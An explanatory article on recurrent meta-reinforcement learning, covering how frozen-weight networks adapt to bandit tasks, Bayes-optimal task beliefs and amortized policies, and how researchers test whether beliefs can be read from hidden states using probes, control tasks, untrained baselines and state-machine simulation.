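# Reading task beliefs and value estimates from the hidden states of recurrent meta-learners

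## How a recurrent network learns to learn from reward

In meta-reinforcement learning, researchers train a system on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The system is often a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one moment to the next. During training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The researchers then freeze the weights, but the network still improves at an unfamiliar task with experience. Such a network is called a recurrent meta-learner. Because its weights are frozen, whatever it learns about the new task must be held in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs.

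Researchers have searched those activations for beliefs about the current task, predictions of reward, and something like the errors in those predictions. The results bear on the harder question of whether such a network has acquired its own learning objective or has only learned to respond very well to evidence.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one bounded stretch of interaction), usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

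$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that maps data, here the agent's experience, to a policy. People normally write that function by hand, but in meta-reinforcement learning a training process finds all or part of it.

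In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) set out to make reinforcement learning faster. They pointed out that the best game-playing systems of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play to master one Atari game, while the human player in the same comparison needed two hours. They attributed the gap to the lack of a good prior, because a system that starts every game from nothing has to relearn what all games have in common.

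### Two arms, one of them good

A very small problem is enough to show the whole mechanism. An agent faces two levers, or arms. One pays out 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a miss pays 0. The agent does not know which arm is which, and at the start of every episode a fair coin decides. (Problems of this type go by the name of bandits, after the slot machine.)

Suppose an episode lasts 100 pulls. A policy that ignores payouts collects 50 on average, whichever arm it favours, because each arm is the good one half the time. An agent that knew which arm was good would collect 80 on average. A simple rule that uses only the latest pull, staying after a payout and switching after a miss, collects about 68, because it picks the good arm 80 per cent of the time from the second pull onwards.

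An agent that starts out not knowing which arm is better does best by keeping a tally. A reward on the left and a miss on the right count equally as evidence for the left arm, and the opposite results count equally for the right. Always pulling the arm that leads in the tally earns about 79 rewards in 100 pulls. Remembering the whole episode instead of only the last pull therefore adds roughly 11 rewards per 100 pulls, so a training process that raises return can raise it by that much if the network develops this memory.

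### The network and its inputs

The memory of a recurrent network is its hidden state, a vector of activations $h_t$ that the network passes from one time step to the next. At each step the network combines the new input with the old hidden state:

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

An output layer turns the hidden state $h_t$ into action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. There is often a second output, the value head, which uses $h_t$ to predict the return still to come as a single number.

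The input $x_t$ contains the last action and the last reward, along with any observation of the environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, only the training algorithm receives the reward, but here the policy also receives it as an input. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) tested how much this matters by removing only the reward from the inputs. Performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance, as the arithmetic above predicts for a policy that cannot detect whether an action was rewarded.

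The networks in the early bandit experiments were small. Wang and colleagues used 48 LSTM units, which are standard recurrent units with gates that control what they store and release. They also gave the network the number of the current pull. Duan and colleagues used 256 GRU units, which are similar, and added an input flag that marks the end of an episode.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

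Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. For the two-armed example it runs like this:

1. Draw a task from the distribution, which here means tossing the coin that decides which arm is good.
2. Reset the hidden state, so that nothing carries over from the previous task.
3. Run the network for a whole episode. At each pull it updates the hidden state and outputs probabilities, the program samples an arm from them, and the choice and its payout become part of the next input.
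4. Adjust the weights so as to raise the expected return, then go back to the first step.

The full cycle is the outer loop, which changes the weights across tasks. The inner loop runs within the third step, where the weights stay fixed and only the activations change.

The weight adjustment usually follows a policy gradient, a method that makes an action more probable when things went better than predicted after it, and less probable when they went worse. In its basic form the change to the weights is proportional to

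$$\sum_t \big(G_t - v_\theta(h_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards and $v_\theta(h_t)$ is the value head's prediction of it. The bracket is positive after a pleasant surprise. The gradient says which way to push each weight to make the chosen action likelier. A separate term in the training objective pulls the value head's predictions towards the returns that actually followed. Since each hidden state depends on the one before, the gradient also runs backwards through the sequence, and a payout late in the episode can therefore alter how the network records a result from the third pull. That is how a memory gets built by an algorithm that nobody told to build one.

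Some recurrent meta-learners predict value from the same hidden state that drives the policy, while others use a separate network. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with advantage actor-critic, in which policy and value prediction share one recurrent core. In their bandit experiments, Duan and colleagues used a second network with the same architecture to predict returns. This difference matters when looking for value estimates in the hidden state. In both designs, the predictions are used only for training, and Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, discard the value layer afterward.

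A task can also consist of several shorter episodes, such as two runs through the same maze. In this case, Duan and colleagues keep the hidden state between runs and reset it only when the task changes. In their small mazes, the average successful path fell from 52 steps on the first run to 39 on the second. The agent's memory was imperfect, and it sometimes searched again for a target it had already found.

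The outer loop maximises return over the whole encounter with a task, including early mistakes, so an action with a low immediate reward can be worthwhile if it yields information. Wang and colleagues tested this with an eleven-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward identified the best arm. An agent that doesn't yet know which arm is best expects 1.4 from any of the ordinary arms and 0.55 from the informative one. With five pulls per episode, the trained network pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the best arm. The experimenters had made the task easier by giving each possible reward value its own input unit. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) removed this encoding, and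 the conventional recurrent meta-learner struggled in that version.

### Where the method came from

Cotter and Conwell pointed out in 1990 that a network with fixed weights can learn. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained recurrent networks on families of prediction problems, giving the network the correct answer to the previous question as an extra input. After training, the network learned new functions from the same family while its weights stayed fixed. This early work all used supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answers.

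In November 2016, two groups applied this approach to reinforcement learning, where the network gets only a reward and has to find out for itself what to try. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called their method RL² because it uses a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to produce a fast one. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning. The methods are so similar that later authors often use "RL²" for both. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) treats RL² as the first landmark in a line of memory-based learners that leads to DeepMind's much larger Adaptive Agent.

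The two papers differed mostly in their tasks. Duan and colleagues concentrated on tasks with little shared structure, such as bandits whose arms each have an independent random payout probability. They compared their network with the Gittins index, a classical method that scores each arm separately and is optimal for discounted problems of this kind. With five arms and 100 pulls, the network averaged 78.7 payouts, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did worse than the index, 438.9 to 463.7. The same architecture caught up when they trained it to imitate the index's choices, so it was capable of a better strategy than the outer loop had found.

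Wang and colleagues focused more on task structure. In one set of experiments, the two payout probabilities always summed to 1, so every pull was informative about both arms. The running example's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 fall between their "easy" version (0.9 and 0.1) and their "medium" version (0.75 and 0.25). Networks trained on these linked arms did better than a network trained on independent arms when tested on linked arms, but worse when tested on independent ones. The inner loop had learned to rely on the structure of its training tasks, which may not hold in other tasks. Beck and colleagues consider this the main drawback of RL², which can come close to the best policy for its own task distribution but may generalise badly outside it.

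### The first few pulls

After training, the experimenter sets the learning rate to zero and presents new episodes. Wang and colleagues trained the network on independent arms for 20,000 episodes of 100 pulls, then tested it on 300 more episodes. It lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed strategies, but more than the Gittins index. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they reflect the method's potential more than its typical performance.

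On the 0.8 and 0.2 problem, a network close to the best policy would behave roughly as follows. It chooses the first arm arbitrarily, then stays if that arm pays and switches if it misses. So far this matches the stay-or-switch rule, but the difference shows up by the fourth pull. If the left arm pays twice and then misses, the tally still favours left, and the network stays. If the left arm misses, then the right, then the left again, the tally favours right, and the network switches. In both episodes the network approaches the fourth pull with the same weights and the same latest input (left arm, no payout), so the opposite choices can only come from the hidden state.

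Real networks behave much like this. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) tested a trained network on two arms that paid with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and it sampled both before settling on the better one. It took longer to settle when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, and it found the better arm faster if it had trained on linked arms. Alver and Precup used one arm that always paid and one that never did. Their network chose its first arm at random and then pulled the paying arm every time, averaging 9.5 out of 10, the most an agent can get without advance knowledge. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared both the behaviour and the internal workings of networks of this kind with those of optimal agents.

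The speed of this adaptation depends little on the learning rate used in training. In their 2018 simulations, Wang and colleagues ran the outer loop at a learning rate of 0.00005, then fitted a simple learning rule to the frozen network's choices on a bandit whose payout probabilities shifted over time. The learning rate that best fit those choices was orders of magnitude larger, and it rose when the payouts became more volatile, although no one had programmed the rate or its adjustment.

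If the weights do not change, then, what in the activations does the learning, and does it have an aim of its own?

On one view, the outer loop has produced a second reinforcement learning algorithm inside the network, which Wang and colleagues (2016) called a "free-standing RL procedure". A strong reading of this view is that the algorithm also has an inner objective, a criterion the network uses to evaluate and improve its own behaviour. This criterion could differ from the return that the outer loop maximises.

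The other answer is that the hidden state is a running summary of the evidence about the task, and the weights map each summary to an action. The network learns this mapping during training, so it doesn't have to work out the inference from scratch each time it acts. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analyses such systems in a similar way. On this view, only the outer loop has an objective, and what looks like learning is a fixed policy responding to a growing record of evidence.

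## Task beliefs, and why maximising return calls for them

The evidence an agent gathers about its task has a standard mathematical form. At any point in an episode, each task that might be the current one has some probability, given everything that has happened so far. Together these probabilities make up the task belief, also called the task posterior:

$$b_t(w) = p(w \mid \text{history up to step } t)$$

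Here $w$ is a task, and the history is the agent's past actions, observations and rewards. The two-armed problem has only two tasks, "left is good" and "right is good", so the belief can be described by one number, the probability that left is good. It starts at 0.5 because a fair coin picks the good arm.

Bayes' rule turns each new piece of evidence into a new belief. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, write the update for tasks in which the agent also moves between situations, such as positions in a maze. If it takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, receives reward $r_t$ and ends up in $s_{t+1}$, then

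$$b_{t+1}(w) = \frac{R^w(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\, P^w(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, b_t(w)}{\sum_{w'} R^{w'}(r_t \mid s_t, a_t)\, P^{w'}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, b_t(w')}$$

where $R^w$ and $P^w$ are the probabilities of that reward and that next situation under task $w$. The numerator multiplies each task's old probability by how well the task predicted what just happened. The denominator rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

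The levers have no situations to move between, so only the payout matters. Suppose the agent pulls left and it pays. A good left arm does this with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, which gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

A second payout on the left raises the belief to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second pull misses instead, both products are 0.16 and the belief returns to 0.5. Each result multiplies or divides the odds on left by 4, so when left leads the tally by $d$, the belief is $4^d/(1+4^d)$, and either can be computed from the other.

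The agent's policy does not appear in the update. Humplik and colleagues show that it cancels because the agent chose its action without access to $w$, so the probability of that choice is the same under every task. A researcher can therefore work out the correct belief for any history, whichever network produced it.

### The unknown task as a hidden state

Most reinforcement learning theory concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, the agent sees the current state, and that state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only a signal that depends on the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the idea with a robot that has a map of its office building but can't always tell one corridor from another.

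Humplik and colleagues treat an unknown task in the same way. They add the task $w$ to the state, making the full state $(s, w)$, and hide $w$ from the agent. The task is drawn once, at the start, and never changes. This turns a family of tasks into one decision problem with one hidden variable. This problem is also known as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses this framing to explain RL².

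In the textbook POMDP, the agent usually updates its belief from observations alone. A belief about the task must also be updated from rewards, because in a bandit they are the only evidence about the task. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) includes past costs in the history for the same reason.

Humplik and colleagues prove that an agent in a POMDP can do as well using only the current situation and the belief as it could using its entire history. The expected reward of an action is its average reward over the possible tasks, weighted by the belief. At a belief of 0.8, the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, however the agent arrived at 0.8. The same weighting gives the probability of each thing the agent might see next, and the update formula then gives the next belief.

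The rest of the argument runs backwards from the end of the episode. On the last pull only the expected payouts matter, and the belief fixes those. On the pull before, the best choice depends on the payouts now and on the beliefs that might follow, and the current belief fixes both. The same reasoning carries back to the first pull. (In an episode of fixed length the number of pulls left can matter too, and it counts as part of the situation.)

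To maximise return, the agent needs the whole distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the most probable state alone is not enough in general, because an agent that is lost may do better to look for a landmark first. Similarly, an agent would pick the same arm whether it believed that arm was best with probability 0.55 or 0.99, but giving up reward for a hint could make sense only at 0.55.

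The reward in the reformulated problem is averaged over the agent's belief. If the model of the world behind that belief is correct, this average is the reward the agent should expect. Kaelbling and colleagues also note that the agent seems to be rewarded for merely believing that things are good. This would be a poor objective if the agent could choose what to believe, but Bayes' rule sets its belief.

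### Training on samples of the Bayes-optimal problem

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return when tasks come from a known distribution and the current task is unknown. It maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_w p(w)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, w}[G]$$

where the expectation is the average return of policy $\pi$ on task $w$. Computing this policy exactly is out of reach for all but the simplest problems. The outer loop does something cheaper, and works with the average return over $N$ tasks drawn from $p(w)$:

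$$J(\pi) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} G^{(n)}$$

Ortega and colleagues argue from this that the two objectives differ only in that one is exact and the other is estimated from samples. The network never receives $w$, so it can't follow a separate policy for each task. It has to learn a single policy that chooses actions from histories and does well on average across tasks. If the sample is large and training finds the best such policy, that policy is approximately Bayes-optimal, even though the algorithm doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule.

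The posterior probabilities enter through the training data. Suppose 100,000 training episodes begin with a pull of the left arm. Left is the good arm in about 50,000 of them and pays in 40,000 of those. It also pays in 10,000 of the episodes where it is the bad arm. So left is the good arm in 80 per cent of the 50,000 episodes that open with a payout, as Bayes' rule gave. In these episodes, pulling left again pays in 34,000 and switching to the right pays in 16,000. The weight updates for this history therefore favour staying with left, by the margin that a belief of 0.8 implies. Ortega and colleagues describe such data as "Bayes-filtered".

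Ortega and colleagues illustrate the result with a network that only predicts. It sees tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and gives the probability that the next toss is heads. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after $t$ tosses is $(n_H + 1)/(t + 2)$, where $n_H$ is the number of heads. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same internal state, and the possible states form a grid of counts. They trained a network of 20 LSTM units on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The plot closely resembled the grid.

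Acting is harder to learn than predicting because an agent's choices determine which evidence it gets, whereas a network's predictions don't affect how a coin lands. The outer loop must therefore improve the policy while also training the network to infer the task. A poor early policy may rarely produce the episodes needed to find a better one.

The argument also depends on conditions that can fail. The network must be able to represent the optimal policy, which requires enough distinct memory states to hold the evidence. Training must also reach the optimum, an assumption that Ortega and colleagues call "very strong". In the 50-armed bandit described earlier, training did not reach the optimum, although the network had enough capacity.

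Results from Humplik and colleagues also suggest that training a belief on return alone can be inefficient. They gave an agent a separate belief network and trained that network to predict the true task, which the designer of the training tasks knows. Each true task is a sample from the posterior given the history the agent has just seen, so a network that learns to assign these samples high probability is learning the posterior. Across four simulated control problems, including one in which a cheetah must find an unknown target speed, this agent outperformed every agent trained without such supervision.

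In a harder problem, a rolling robot had to discover a hidden sequence of up to four neighbouring tiles on a three-by-three grid. Once it had found the first two tiles, its belief about the third concentrated on the neighbours of the second. This shows what a successfully learned task belief looks like, but the belief came from direct supervision, so it is not evidence that networks trained only for return form such beliefs.

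The last condition is that the test tasks come from the training distribution. Suppose a network trained on arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 is tested on arms with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Two rewards from the left arm justify a belief of only 0.69 that it is the better arm, but a network that had learned the old update would still arrive at 0.94. Its choices would stay correct here, because following the tally is optimal for both pairs of arms. But its confidence would be wrong, and in a task where it could give up some reward for more information, the error would lower its return. Episodes longer than those in training raise a similar problem, since the network may reach memory states it never encountered in training.

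### What the hidden state has to keep

A network could satisfy all these conditions without storing anything that looks like a list of probabilities. It might keep a complete record of the episode, for instance. With two arms and two outcomes there are 1,048,576 possible histories of ten pulls, but the tally after ten pulls takes only 11 values. Most of the record makes no difference to the belief, as these pull counts show:

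| Pulls so far | Left paid | Left missed | Right paid | Right missed | Lead of left | Belief in left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information needed to infer the task. The full record and the four counts in each row are both sufficient statistics. A minimal sufficient statistic keeps only the information needed, so it gives the first three rows the same value. The tally and the belief both do this. A belief is therefore a minimal sufficient statistic written as a probability distribution over tasks, but a network might hold the same information as a tally or in some less familiar code.

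What counts as minimal depends on the task distribution. If each arm has its own payout probability, drawn independently, the tally no longer holds enough information. Mikulik and colleagues note that an agent can then act optimally by remembering the successes and failures of each arm. The two histories in the table, which lead to the same belief in the linked problem, now lead to different beliefs. If every payout probability is equally likely beforehand, the first row gives expected payouts of 1/2 on the left and 1/3 on the right, while the second gives 3/5 and 1/2.

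Training a network to maximise return doesn't push it to discard unnecessary distinctions between histories. It can store heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads as different states without losing return, as long as it makes the same predictions from both. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their trained networks kept such distinctions. Ortega and colleagues note that training from different starting weights can produce different state machines, meaning different sets of memory states and transitions between them. So even a network that behaves optimally may store its belief mixed with details of the history that it doesn't need.

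An agent can also act optimally with less than a belief. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, define an information state as a summary of the history that, together with the next action, gives the correct expected reward and the correct probabilities for its own next value. They show that an agent can act on any information state without losing return. A belief is an information state, but a short window of recent events generally isn't. For example, the stay-or-switch rule from the running example uses only the last pull. When that pull was a payout on the left, the left arm's expected payout is 0.76 if the pull before was also a payout on the left, but 0.5 if it was a miss on the left.

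Even an information state may contain more than the agent needs to choose its action. Suppose three pulls remain and left leads the tally by either 3 or 5. The beliefs are 0.985 and 0.999, and the expected payouts differ slightly. But the agent will see only two more results before its final choice, too few to overturn a lead of 3. Left is the best arm for every remaining pull in both cases, so a network can merge the two states without losing reward. Humplik and colleagues note more generally that many tasks don't require the full belief for optimal action.

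*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports John Wentworth's result that a system that maximises expected utility without unnecessary randomness chooses its actions as a deterministic function of the posterior, so two histories with the same posterior lead to the same action. This does not imply that the system stores the posterior, since even a policy that always pulls left is trivially a function of it.

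A simpler argument gives a lower bound on memory. If two histories leave the network in the same hidden state, it will respond identically to whatever comes next. An optimal network must therefore separate any two histories that require different actions after some shared continuation. For example, left is the better choice for the fourth pull both after three straight payouts on the left and after two payouts and a miss there. If the next two pulls on the left both miss, left is still better after the first history, but right is better after the second. The network has to store the difference between the histories two pulls before it affects any choice. Early in a long episode, the network must keep nearly the whole tally of payouts and misses, but it needs to keep less as the remaining pulls run out.

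### The amortized policy

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many later uses. An amortized policy is a learned mapping from history to action whose cost of inference and planning was paid during training. For a recurrent meta-learner, the update $h_t = f_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1})$ does the work of Bayes' rule, and the output layer does the work of planning:

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t) \approx \pi^*(a \mid s_t, b_t)$$

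where $\pi^*$ is the Bayes-optimal policy.

Kaelbling and colleagues built an explicit example well before recurrent meta-learners were trained this way. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. The researchers used an algorithm to solve the problem over the space of beliefs, then converted the solution into a small graph in which each node specifies an action and each sound leads to another node. The resulting policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door.

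At that point the correct belief is 0.97, but the graph doesn't contain probabilities, the prize or the penalty. The algorithm used the penalty of 100 only while solving the problem, though an observer might well describe the agent as afraid of the tiger. If the penalty fell from 100 to 1, an agent following the graph would go on listening as before, whereas one that planned afresh would stop listening and open a door at random, because that would now earn more per step.

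A trained network is harder to inspect than this graph, but the amortized account still makes predictions about it. A capable network trained only to maximise return should carry something equivalent to a task belief, at least where differences in belief will affect its later actions. It may also carry details of its history that the belief doesn't need. Its responses to evidence should reflect the training distribution, even when the test tasks come from a different one.

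The outer loop's objective should also determine how the network uses the belief. Ortega and colleagues show that training a network to predict the actions of experts who know the task produces Thompson sampling. If both such a network and one trained to maximise return held a belief of 0.8 in the two-armed problem, the first would pull left 80 per cent of the time and the second would pull left every time.

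On this account, the network has no aim beyond the return it was trained to maximise, and even that return need not be represented inside it. A network with an inner objective would also need to keep track of its task. We should therefore expect to find a task belief in the hidden state on either view, so finding one can't show which is right.

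## What counts as reading a variable from a hidden state

A researcher who reports a task belief in a hidden state may be making one of three claims. The weakest is that one can calculate the belief from the network's activations. A stronger claim is that the network's states and transitions match those of a known model, such as an ideal Bayesian agent. The strongest is that changing the belief inside the network changes its behaviour in the way the new belief predicts. Each claim has its own test, and a network can pass the test for a weaker claim but fail the test for a stronger one.

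### Decoding with a probe

A probe is a separate model that predicts a chosen variable from hidden states. To look for the belief in the two-armed problem, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the network for several hundred episodes, and saves the hidden state after every pull. Bayes' rule gives the correct belief for each history, and the researcher fits the probe to predict that belief from the saved state.

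A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\hat{y}_t = w \cdot h_t + c$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving along it raises the prediction. A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong scale for the variable. In the two-armed problem, the logarithm of the odds on left is proportional to the tally, so a linear probe that recovers one recovers the other. The probability is not proportional to the tally, since it rises by 0.30 between a tie and a lead of 1 but by only 0.01 between leads of 3 and 4. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can handle either scale. But it can also do much of the calculation itself, in which case its success is weaker evidence about the network under study.

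The researcher should score the probe on episodes not used to fit it. This guards against a probe that has memorised its training data, but only weakly in a small task. Three pulls on a two-armed bandit with binary rewards can produce only 64 histories, so the early parts of 500 test episodes will mostly repeat histories from 500 training episodes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, faced the same problem in language. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They also made a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy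 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural network gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling. Shrinking it to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made the score more informative.

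For a bandit, the equivalent control gives every distinct history its own random number. Another control is to shuffle the true beliefs among the saved states, which breaks the link between state and belief altogether and shows how well a probe scores by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts shuffling to quantities that vary continuously, as beliefs and values do. It permutes the targets, refits the probe ten times, and reports

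$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}$$

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than the control.

Shuffling beliefs across a whole dataset can still leave a shortcut undetected. Beliefs tend to become more confident as an episode goes on, so a probe could predict confidence from the pull number, which some recurrent meta-learners receive as an input. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling labels only among states at the same position in a sequence. A researcher studying bandits could shuffle beliefs only among states from the same pull. If a probe trained on the real beliefs still does better than one trained on the shuffled beliefs, it must be using more than the pull number.

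Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74 per cent on randomly assigned tags, although other tests suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper's explanation is that a representation may itself contain the information the control task needs, in this case the identity of the word. Similarly, if a recurrent network stored its whole history, a probe could easily learn random labels for histories. The hidden state might still encode the task belief, but the probe's score could not establish that it did.

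The raw history is another useful baseline. A linear probe given only the record of past pulls, each marked as one of four outcomes, can compute the tally exactly by putting a weight of 1 on the two outcomes that favour left and −1 on the two that favour right. In this problem, then, a linear probe that succeeds on the hidden state shows that the network has kept the evidence, but not that it has computed anything from it. Arms with independent payout probabilities make a better test, because the expected payout of an arm is then a ratio of counts, which no weighted sum of past outcomes gives exactly. If a linear probe reads that ratio more accurately from the hidden state than from the record, the network has probably done some of the calculation.

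### Untrained networks also let beliefs through

The control that most complicates claims about decoding is an untrained network. Mikulik and colleagues compared their trained networks with the same architecture at its random starting weights. In the bandit tasks, the hidden state had 512 numbers and an episode lasted 20 pulls. They fed both versions the same sequences of actions and rewards, generated by the trained network, and fitted another neural network to predict the statistics an ideal Bayesian agent would keep from the hidden states. They fitted it on 500 episodes and tested it on another 500. The error often did not differ significantly between the untrained and trained networks.

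They attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A randomly weighted recurrent network mixes each new input into its old state, and two different input histories almost never produce exactly the same state. So the hidden state is a nearly complete record of the inputs, even though nobody trained the network to remember anything.

A single number can do the same. Code the four outcomes as 1 for a payout on the left, 2 for a miss on the left, 3 for a payout on the right and 4 for a miss on the right. Then update a memory by the fixed rule

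$$h_t = \frac{h_{t-1}}{10} + x_t$$

starting from 0. A miss on the left, a miss on the right and a payout on the left take the memory to 2, then 4.2, then 1.42. Its digits are the episode in reverse order. A flexible probe could learn to unpack them, find that left leads by 1, and report a belief of 0.8. All the inference would be in the probe. A real network's trace is less tidy and eventually fades, but it has hundreds of numbers to hold it.

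Before fitting their map, Mikulik and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the few directions along which they varied most, keeping as many as the ideal agent's statistics required. In the bandit with two independent, uniformly distributed payout probabilities, these directions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance before training and 96 per cent after it. So neither the compactness of the states nor the success of the decoder distinguished a trained network from an untrained one.

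Kuo and colleagues found the effect again with a different kind of recurrent unit and episodes of 40 pulls. Even before the recurrent networks were trained, a separate neural network could map the activity of their 256 recurrent units onto the correct belief statistics with low error. It could not do this from a narrow layer of eight units later in the same untrained networks, presumably because that layer retains less of the trace. They conclude that decoding alone can't establish that two representations are equivalent.

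Trained networks may still have beliefs, but the finding means that their decoding scores need to be compared with those of untrained networks, using the same probe and input sequences. If the scores are equal, the decoding result doesn't distinguish a belief from a memory of the raw events.

### Matching the network to a known model

State-machine simulation is a stricter criterion than successful decoding. A state machine has a set of states, a transition function $g$ that gives the next state from the current state and input, and an output function $f$. A recurrent network with frozen weights and an ideal agent that updates a tally and uses it to choose are both state machines.

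Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if there is a map $\phi$ from the states of $N$ to the states of $M$ such that, for every state $s$ that $N$ can reach and every input $x$,

$$\phi\big(g_N(x, s)\big) = g_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad f_N(x, s) = f_M\big(x, \phi(s)\big)$$

The first condition is that updating a state of $N$ and then translating it must give the same result as translating it and then updating. The second is that the outputs must agree. Mikulik and colleagues call two machines computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

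A trained network will not satisfy these equations exactly, so the researchers measure how far it falls short. They feed the same inputs to both machines, record both sequences of states, and fit $\phi$ as a small neural network. The state dissimilarity on held-out episodes is

$$D_s = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert \phi(s^N_t) - s^M_t \big\rVert^2$$

averaged over episodes. The output dissimilarity, $D_o$, compares what $N$ does from its own states with what $M$ does from the translated states. Since a bandit can have several equally good policies, both groups compare rewards there and not individual choices. They repeat the whole procedure with the machines exchanged, which gives four numbers.

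The direction matters because a map can merge states but can't split them. A network might store the tally $d$ and also, unnecessarily, the arm it pulled first. Its hidden state is then $(d, +1)$ if it began on the left and $(d, -1)$ if it began on the right. To translate this network into the ideal agent, $\phi$ only has to drop the second number. In the other direction, $\phi$ receives only the tally and has to produce a single hidden state. When the tally is 1, the network is sometimes at $(1, +1)$ and sometimes at $(1, -1)$. If both are equally common, the best output is $(1, 0)$, and the squared error is 1 every time.

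If the policy ignores the second number, the outputs still agree and the mismatch shows up only in $D_s$. In a real network the outputs may disagree, because $(1, 0)$ is a state the network never enters during an episode.

The opposite failure is possible as well, as a comparison of four networks shows:

| What the network keeps | $D_s$ from network to ideal agent | $D_s$ from ideal agent to network |
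|---|---|---|
| Only the tally | Low | Low |
| The tally and the first arm pulled | Low | High |
| Nothing, so its state never changes | High | Low |
| A nearly complete trace, without training | Low | High |

In the direction from network to ideal agent, $D_s$ is the held-out error of a nonlinear probe, so an untrained network can do well on it. The output test detects such a network because the network's own choices earn far less than the ideal agent's choices from the translated states. The reverse direction also detects it, because many histories can produce the same tally. For trained networks, Mikulik and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues both found a better match from network to ideal agent than in the reverse direction.

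To measure $D_o$ in the reverse direction, Mikulik and colleagues had to put a translated state into the network. The ideal agent's statistics determined only the first few directions of variation in that state, and the researchers set the others to their averages. A poor match could therefore occur because the network tracks something other than those statistics, or because the constructed state is unlike any the network normally visits.

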